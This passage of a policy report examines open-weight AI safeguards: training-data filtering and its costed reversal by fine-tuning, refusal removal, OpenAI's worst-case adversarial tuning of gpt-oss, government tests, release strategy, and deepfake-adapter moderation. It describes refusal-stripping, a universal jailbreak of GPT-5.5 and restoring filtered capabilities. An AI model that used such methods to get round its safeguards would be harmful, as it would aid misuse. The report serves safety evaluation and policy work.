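Even a small rise in the rate of labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text, but the model then gets worse at other subjects too.

Models with medical tokens removed from their training data could still learn which medical requests to refuse, although one worry about filtering is that a model might need to know a subject to do this. After the same refusal training, these models refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine token filtering with refusal training, though an operator could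 still remove the refusals.

### Suppressing a subject during training

A model trained on a filtered dataset still learns something about the missing subject from related texts that remain. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject, and tests this approach on medicine.

They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training data. They then trained the model on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they added one suppression step on documents from the most medical 5%. In its simplest form, an ordinary step moves the weights θ in the direction that lowers the loss, and a suppression step moves them in the direction that raises it:

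ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × gradient of the loss on permitted text

suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

Here η is the size of an ordinary step and c is the strength of the suppression, which was 5 for most of the models and 3 for the largest. Over 10,000 ordinary steps, the model would receive 200 suppression steps. Training a finished model to suppress a subject usually damages its other abilities, but here ordinary training continues and can repair much of the damage.

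The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The researchers applied RMU to the document-filtered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering plus RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
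| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. The largest DETER model had almost the same general loss as the unfiltered model, but did somewhat worse on biology questions than the document-filtered model.

Glarou and Jaggi point out that all these amounts are small. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.010% of what the largest model processed in training. Predicting medical papers well is also only one sign of recovery. On medical questions, DETER kept its advantage over document filtering until the end of the longest attack, but token filtering had caught up by then. The researchers have not tried combining DETER with token filtering or tested models with more than about a billion parameters.

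### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filters miss some dangerous text and discard some useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The paper's method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), keeps the dangerous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a part that the developer can remove.

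The developer reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for the dangerous subject and sorts the training texts into three groups. Texts that clearly concern the subject change only the reserved weights. The model processes clearly harmless texts with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. Texts that are hard to classify can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

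The method's advantage over filtering comes from the third group. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in the subject, unlabelled texts about it also mainly change those weights. A dangerous document that the classifier missed therefore does less harm than it would in a filtered dataset.

Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and compared ways of removing their knowledge of biology. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it needed 6% more compute to reach a given level of general knowledge. They then fine-tuned the models on biology until they matched the unfiltered model. This took 92 million tokens after SGTM, 13 million after the unlearning method RMU, and 85 million after filtering out only biology articles. It also took 92 million after a stricter filter that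 removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. SGTM therefore preserves more useful knowledge than strict filtering but is no harder to undo.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a related method, GRAM, that can separate several subjects in one training run. They add a small module for each subject to every layer. If h is the layer's input, its output is

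core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the developer keeps the module and 0 if they remove it. Texts about a subject always train its module, but they also train the core some of the time. This makes the model better at the subject when the module is present, at the price of leaving some of the knowledge in the core.

Roland and colleagues tested the method on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. In further tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the effect grew with model size, as it does with filtering. The removed knowledge was harder to restore than after unlearning, but the test attack used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a larger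 attack to restore some of it.

Both methods could let a developer sell trusted laboratories access to a complete model through a closed service and publish a reduced version. The developer has to delete the reserved weights or modules from the published file, because an operator could switch them back on if they were only switched off.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

A protein language model is an AI model that reads a protein as a string of amino acids and learns to fill in missing ones. Scientists can use it to predict how a mutation will affect the protein, but such models might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already filter the training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open excludes many viral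 proteins.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how well filtering works and how hard it is to undo. The team, which included several AISI researchers, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the data), while the narrowest removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans (0.1%).

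Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their predictions of mutations in viral proteins improved considerably. Models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. At the largest size, most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the influenza family showed almost no effect in the mutation test.

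The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. At 3 billion parameters, the broadly filtered model needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs to match the unfiltered one at filling in viral proteins (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations). The range is wide because they scored the model at only four points during fine-tuning. To convert this into money, they assumed that an H100 works at 34% of its maximum speed, which gives about 1.21 exaFLOPs per hour, and that renting one costs $4 an hour:

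24 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 20 hours, and 20 hours × $4 ≈ $80

The full range is 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79. Restoring the average performance on mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, which would cost about $16 to $23.

These results come from one family of models, with a single training run for each model and filter. They measure skill with viral proteins, which falls far short of the ability to cause harm. The researchers left out the cost of finding the data because most relevant protein sequences are public. They found that filtering mainly affected the viral families it removed, so they suggest that restricting access to new data on dangerous viruses could help.

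### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer version of the H100. That is 34 H200-hours in total, or 8.5 per run on average. Two of the four runs trained only adapters, so Maiwald and colleagues allowed close to 10 hours for a run that changes all the weights:

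10 H200-hours × $5 an hour = $50

If the 17 hours applied to each run instead of all four, one attack would cost $170. The number of calculations supports the lower figure. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the attack needed

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 exaFLOPs

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. At 1.21 exaFLOPs an hour, one run would therefore take a little over 10 hours.

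Filtering is ten times more resistant to fine-tuning than defences that fail within a few hundred steps, but it is still cheap to undo. At half a cent per step, 300 steps cost $1.50, so even a thirtyfold improvement would raise the price only to about $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attack used "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and they argue that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

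An attack costs far less than training because a filtered model has already learned language and most of science. By the same calculation, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens would take about 19,000 H200-hours and cost roughly $94,000. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text.

The next table applies Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions to the two studies that did not estimate a cost. The models differ in size and the researchers defined recovery differently, so the rows are not a ranking. The first row gives the length of the longest attack, not the point where the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one.

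| Study | Model size | Protection | Tokens of fine-tuning | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Document filtering | 305 million | About $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | No viral proteins | 0.8–1.3 billion | $47–79 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | SGTM | 92 million | About $0.50 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Document filtering | 0.10 million | Under $0.01 |
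| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | DETER | 2.09 million | About $0.04 |

On these assumptions, DETER's twentyfold advantage over filtering lengthens the attack from about 2 seconds to about 40 seconds on one H100. An attacker would spend far longer than that preparing the data and finding settings that work.

The attack should cost more for larger models, since every token takes more computing. If 305 million tokens were also enough for a model 100 times the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, the attack would cost about $5,000. It is unclear whether that much text would be enough. In the protein study, larger models needed more fine-tuning data to recover. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, larger document-filtered models needed slightly less. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of the amount they had trained on. None of the four studies in the table tested a model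 close to the size of today's leading open models.

Computing may also cost an attacker less than data and expertise. The $50 estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Texts more dangerous than WMDP's would be even harder to obtain. If so, filtering offers the most protection when the missing knowledge is scarce, and much less for viral proteins, whose sequences anyone can download.

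An attacker who has gathered the necessary texts also has less need of the model, because the texts already contain the knowledge. But as with other safeguards, if the first attacker publishes the retrained model, others don't have to repeat the work.

### Why cyber skill is hard to filter out

Most of this evidence concerns biology and medicine, where a classifier can usually recognise the relevant texts. Hacking skill is harder to isolate because much of it is ordinary programming skill. A programmer looking for a bug and an attacker looking for a security hole both have to work out what a program will do with unexpected input. A model that learns to do this from harmless code can use it for either task.

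A developer could filter out hacking manuals and published attack code. This would remove some specialised knowledge, but a model good at programming might work out much of it again. Removing the code that teaches the underlying skill would ruin the model as a programming assistant, and programming help is one of the main reasons people use open models. Defenders would also lose a tool for finding and fixing their own security holes.

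O'Brien and colleagues explain their success by saying they expect filtering to work for precise facts found in a small share of documents, while programming skill comes from a very large share. Rathi and Radford add that classifiers look for text about a subject and may miss text that improves a skill without mentioning it.

Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module shows the limits of this kind of filter. They trained the module on research papers about cybersecurity, while the core of the model learned from general code in every language except Lisp. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting cybersecurity papers, but the core kept what it had learned from the code. The test did not measure whether the core could find a security hole.

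### Filtering pictures

Training data for image generators can itself be illegal. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list linked to child sexual abuse material, including more than 1,000 confirmed images. Developers have to remove such pictures to avoid copying and using records of real abuse. But removing them does not stop a generator from producing new abuse images, because it can combine subjects it learned from separate, legal pictures.

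For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI used a classifier to remove sexually explicit pictures from the training data. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, who developed the erasure method ESD, compared version 2.0 with version 1.4 on prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

A developer could instead remove an entire subject that abuse images require, such as children. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examines this kind of defence, called concept filtering. If a dataset contained 100 million pictures of children, a classifier that found 99% of them would still miss a million. A model that had learned nothing about children would also be useless for illustrating a schoolbook or a family scene.

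Even if filtering removed every picture of children from an image model's training data, an operator could teach the model that subject afterward, as with concept erasure. Scarce data might hold back someone retraining a language model on dangerous biology, but ordinary pictures of children are easy to find.

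## Testing before release and the choice to withhold weights

Publishing the weights is the last decision about a model that its developer fully controls. Until then, the developer can retrain the model, offer it only as a hosted service or keep it private. The developer therefore has to judge the danger correctly before publishing.

### Testing the model an attacker would use

An attacker can remove an open model's refusals, so the developer also has to test what the model can do without them. Developers often estimate a model's danger from how often it refuses harmful requests, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures only the version the developer ships.

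Few developers seem to test their models with the safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done so. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four criteria for evaluating open models and applied them to 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

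Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at FAR.AI, built software that tests a model before and after removing its safeguards. It multiplies two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is how much a result changes when the safeguards are removed.

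The team tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while those with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in every model, the product of compliance and accuracy would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. A developer who tested only the original models would conclude that the largest was about as safe as the smallest.

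The measure is crude because WMDP's harmless questions may be easier than the ones an attacker needs answered. The models also had only ordinary refusal training, so the size of the gap can't be generalized to models with tamper-resistant safeguards.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

An attacker with money and skill can go beyond removing refusals and train the model to be better at causing harm. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b before the company published its weights in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

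They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges that involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. They kept the altered weights private.

They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and had judged o3 to be below that level.

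In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

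Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints. The unaltered model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program but would risk detection on a live system.

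OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models without substantially advancing them, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look riskier than it was, because the researchers gave none of those models the same harmful training. Other limitations make it look less risky. The training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown security holes in real software, the tools were basic, and the researchers did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Leaving those texts out may not have mattered much, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini.

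### Government tests of open models

Government institutes have tested newer and more capable open models, but less aggressively. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US institute CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. It never refused on ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks on software with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did.

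CAISI did not test any version with its refusals removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The UK's AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of GLM-5.2, and thinks its tests slightly underestimate what the model can do.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, after the company had launched it as a hosted service and a few days before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack that AISI had also used to test GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 steps, and the most capable US models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome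 browser, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attack or the browser tasks.

In cybersecurity, these scores may be close to what an attacker could get from the same models, if extra training adds as little as it did for gpt-oss. In biology, where refusals hid much of what gpt-oss could do, tests of an unaltered model are likely to miss more.

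### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's decision relied on marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Publishing a model adds little risk if equally capable models are already cheap and easy to get. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with those already available. This comparison is a reasonable test for a single release, because withholding a model that has many equivalents would deprive legitimate users and barely inconvenience attackers.

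A test that compares each new model only with existing open models can permit a large increase in risk over a series of releases. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year with the help of existing open models, and each new release increases the number by 3%. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little. But after ten releases there are about 134 attacks a year, and the eleventh developer measures its own 3% against that higher number. Few people would approve a single release that increased attacks by a third. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. In practice, a developer would also set a limit on dangerous capability that no open release may exceed, even if earlier models have come close to it.

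The result also depends on what the developer assumes people could do without the release. For an attacker, a closed model with similar abilities is a poor substitute for an open one, because its provider can still intervene. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse as an upper estimate of what attackers could get out of a closed model. Comparing an open model with such an estimate can make the marginal risk of releasing it look too small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers can use open weights to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, so an open release may also make closed models less safe.

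*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes scaling precautions to how an open model compares with the best closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while those well below them would need only simplified evaluation. But because the best closed models keep improving, an open model that trails them by a wide margin next year could be more dangerous than any open model today and still receive only simplified evaluation.

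### Staged release, vetted users and separate versions

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it by releasing the model in stages. It might start with a few outside testers, then offer a hosted service to vetted customers, then open the service to everyone, and publish the weights last. At each stage before the last, it can observe how people misuse the model and decide to go no further. Kimi K3 had a short version of this schedule, with 11 days between its launch on July 16 and Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. This gave the two government institutes time for a preliminary cyber test on a limited set of tasks.

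*Beyond the Binary* proposes tying each degree of openness to evidence that the developer can manage the risks, so that more dangerous models stay at a less open stage. No common standard exists for how much evidence is enough.

Some models' weights never need to be released, because the people with the best reasons to use a dangerous capability can get it through a closed service. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public but limited help with risky cyber tasks to vetted users in its Trusted Access programme. Anthropic restricted access to its comparable model, Mythos, altogether. Vetting is only as effective as the safeguards that block unvetted users. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

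Vetted access does not help people who need to run a model on their own machines. For them, a developer could publish a second version without the dangerous capability, for example by deleting one of the removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested. The developer would still have to attack the reduced version, as OpenAI attacked gpt-oss, to find out how easily someone could restore the capability.

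### The July 2026 dispute

Kimi K3 also set off a political argument. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to leading US models in performance at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies. On July 24, technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that it had 25 signatories on the first day. More than 70 had signed within days, and 235 by early August, when Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI had joined late.

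The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues against prohibiting them for several reasons. Startups and universities can build on open models without paying frontier prices, and customers avoid depending on one supplier. Closed models can also fail or suffer breaches that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let many more researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and ask the government to fund shared computing and data and to avoid premature restrictions.

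In a reply Anthropic published on July 27, Dario Amodei says the company has never called for a ban on open-weight models. He calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees with the letter about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. He also argues that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the likely attackers are not legitimate US businesses. He would instead restrict chip sales to China, stop large-scale copying of closed models through distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

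Neither side therefore supports a ban. They disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's examples come from cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter could be right about cybersecurity and Amodei about biology. The letter does not discuss biological weapons, and Amodei leaves it to testing to determine whether his fear is justified.

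The two sides also differ on how much evidence should come before a restriction. Published weights can't be withdrawn once harm appears, which is a strong reason to test them before release rather than wait for demonstrated harm, as a maker reasonably could with a product it can recall. But a testing rule would be a ban in practice if no open model could pass it, and Amodei does not say what result should block a release. Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the signatories include companies that sell chips, host open models or build products on them.

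### What one developer's restraint achieves

If a company decides that its model is too dangerous to publish, a competitor can still publish a similar one. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the competitor may do so after minimal evaluation. One company's restraint therefore mostly delays the release of such a model, and the length of the delay depends on how far the company's model is ahead of the open ones.

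If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3, operators would have had to use GLM-5.2 or another weaker model until another developer caught up. Attackers would have lost very little if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, since OpenAI's own study found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. The companies with the most capable open models can do the most to limit misuse by delaying release, but they also give up the most customers and attention.

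Delaying the release of weights helps if defenders use the time. AISI describes the months between when a capability appears in closed models and when it reaches open ones as time to prepare, and developers can make that time more useful by giving vetted defenders early access. Preventing release altogether would require every developer able to build such a model to agree. Amodei accepts that testing would have to happen worldwide, including in China, to work. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would also be at risk from them.

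## Repositories, hosting services and payment companies

Most people who want an altered version of an open-weight model rely on companies other than the developer to find, download or run it, and these companies can refuse to help. Most evidence on what happens when they refuse comes from sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, because people openly share large numbers of adapters for making them.

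### An adapter's route from upload to use

If someone trains an adapter on photographs of a woman without her consent and shares it, and strangers use it to make nude pictures of her, several companies could intervene.

| Stage | What a company can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to a repository | Require proof of consent for models of real people, and scan new files | Uploaders can hide what a file is for |
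| Search and tags | Leave the adapter out of search results | A link posted elsewhere still leads to it |
| Download | Require an account, an age check or approval, known as gating | One approved user can pass the file on |
| Complaint | Delete the adapter and ban the uploader | Someone has to find it first, and copies remain |
| Use on a hosted service | Filter requests and pictures | Downloaded copies are unaffected |
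| Use on a rented computer | Close the customer's account | The company rarely sees the requests |
| Sale as an app or website | Remove the app, or refuse to advertise it | People can still visit a website directly |
| Payment | Refuse to process card payments | Free tools need no payment |

Moderators can't judge an adapter by looking at it, as they can a picture, because it is a file of numbers whose effect appears only when someone runs it. Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that a model is also a tool, and that the same file can be used for research or abuse.

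In 2022, Hugging Face had to decide whether to host GPT-4chan, before it had a content policy that covered such cases. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had made the model by fine-tuning a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. The company's CEO, Clément Delangue, first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors run it in a browser or deploy it with one click. That would have put off people without technical skill but left the file available to researchers, such as those working on hate speech detection. Hugging Face's staff eventually blocked access altogether.

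### Counting deepfake models

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how many models people share to depict identifiable individuals. They began with Civitai, a repository that specialises in image generators, and collected public information on every model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity". An initial check found that almost all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of real people.

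By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 models for generating images of real people, with 14,908,183 downloads, or about 430 each. Four in five were LoRA adapters. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About 15% of the models had the tag "sexy", but well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use.

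The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. On Civitai, 1,884 of 10,191 depicted identifiable people, compared with 197 of 5,158 on Hugging Face. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the Civitai sample contained only adapters. Across both sites, 96% of the models depicting identifiable people depicted women.

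The study measures supply better than harm. Hawkins and colleagues produced no images, for ethical reasons, and inferred each model's purpose from its public description. One person can download many models and produce any number of images with each. The count also leaves out models that people exchange privately.

A small group of uploaders supplied most of the models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had posted a "Celebrity" model, about half (1,397) had posted only one, and the rest had posted about 96% of the total. One account had posted 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning such users as well as deleting their models, and requiring evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person.

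Civitai's ban on sexual images of real people covered the pictures on its pages but not what a model could produce, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest example images. Hugging Face hosted nearly 200 of the models, although its policy already prohibited content published without the consent of the people represented. Civitai enforced its rules on children more actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models designed to produce photorealistic minors.

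Even perfect enforcement would not stop people from making their own adapters. Online guides describe training one with as few as 20 pictures, in about 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Repositories matter most to people who lack the skill or patience to train their own.

### Civitai loses its card processor

In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would pause credit card payments from May 23 because it had lost its payment processor. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, users could then no longer start memberships or buy Buzz, the site currency they spent on generating images.

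Civitai had already tightened its content rules under pressure from payment companies. That month it also announced a ban on models that depict real people, and gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited both payment companies and new laws in the US and Europe. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper production of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

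Before Civitai announced the ban, users had begun organising on the chat service Discord to save the models. They downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, and some used software that transferred them in batches. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported more than 5,000 there. The reporter worked from a list of deleted models compiled by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who found that Civitai had removed at least 50,000.

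The re-uploaded models had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name did not find them. Users instead went to a separate website where they could look up a deleted model and follow a link to its copy.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still there. A Hugging Face spokesperson said staff were "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked Transformer to report any it knew of. After Transformer sent links, the company removed some of the models but did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

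In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described a user who hosted more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including members of Congress. Most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still appeared to exist, but Hugging Face had deleted some or all of their content.

### Friction and displacement

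The Civitai case shows that a payment company can help change a repository's rules within weeks, but also that users can move the banned models within weeks. The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face were about a tenth of the models Civitai had removed. The share that survived is probably higher, because 404 Media looked for copies on only one site and people could have kept others on their own computers.

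Moving the models made them harder to use. Before the ban, someone browsing Civitai could come across an adapter and pay to generate pictures with it on the same site. Afterwards, they had to know about the separate index and find somewhere else to run the file. This probably put off some casual users but would hardly have stopped members of the Discord group.

It is unclear from these counts whether people made fewer deepfakes. Almost 15 million downloads had occurred by the end of 2024, and every downloaded file kept working. The reports on Hugging Face counted models, not the pictures people made with them. People may also have switched to image editors, which can make a fake nude of someone from a single photograph without an adapter for that person. In that case, adapter downloads could fall while abuse increased.

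Distribution remained concentrated after the ban. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (December 2025) found that a few models accounted for a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos online. One was Wan 2.x, and people obtained altered versions of it largely from a few sites, including Civitai. Not all of those videos depict real people, but the finding suggests that a few repositories' decisions still affect much of the supply.

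### Recognising a model that someone has uploaded again

A repository that deletes a harmful model can try to recognise it when someone uploads it again under another name. The simplest way is to compare file hashes, which are short codes calculated from every byte of a file. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so the repository can keep the hashes of deleted models and block any upload that matches.

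Civitai identified its models by SHA-256, a common type of hash, and Wagner and Cetinic's list included these hashes. Hugging Face could have used the list to block exact copies, whatever their names. But changing a single byte gives a file a completely different hash, so compressing a model, or just saving it in another format, produces a file that no longer matches, even if the model makes the same pictures.

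A weight fingerprint can recognise a copy whose file has been altered, because it compares the model's weights instead of the file. For an adapter, a repository could calculate how it changes the original model's weights and use cosine similarity to compare that change with the one made by a deleted adapter. Stable Diffusion's safety checker uses the same measure for images.

Suppose a deleted adapter changed two weights by (3, 4), and a compressed copy changes them by (3.1, 3.9). The cosine similarity between the two changes is 24.9 ÷ (5 × 4.98), or more than 0.999, so the repository would recognise the copy. Real adapters change millions of weights, so a close match by chance is very unlikely.

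Fingerprints of complete models are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a harmless version of Stable Diffusion and a pornographic one both closely resemble the original. The repository would first have to subtract the original's weights and then compare what remains.

Fingerprints also fail when someone trains a new adapter on the same woman's photographs, because the two adapters may produce similar pictures while changing the weights in quite different ways. Combining several adapters into one file can also make a match harder to detect. Lowering the matching threshold would catch more of these cases but would also flag unrelated models.

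Another source of information is lineage, the record of which model an altered version came from. Uploaders can declare it on a model's page, and file names sometimes reveal it. The names of the adapters that Transformer found in 2026 showed that they were for use with BigLust, a model used mainly for pornographic images. An adapter built for such a model that depicts a real person is very likely meant for sexual deepfakes, even if its example pictures are modest.

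Uploaders can leave a model's lineage blank or lie about it. A repository can partly check the declared lineage, because an adapter fits only models whose layers have the right sizes. This check identifies a family of models, but not the person an adapter depicts. If the adapter is for a general-purpose generator, the repository also can't tell from the lineage whether people will use the adapter for portraits or pornography.

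Moderators can use hashes and fingerprints to identify a file only if it is related to one already on record. For a new model, they need a complaint, a revealing description or a test of its output.

### Image editors on Hugging Face's servers

Hugging Face also runs models for visitors through web pages called Spaces. Anyone can publish a Space, and others can use it in a browser without installing anything. In an image-editing Space, a person can upload a photograph, type a request and receive an altered version. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested these image-editing Spaces for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms.

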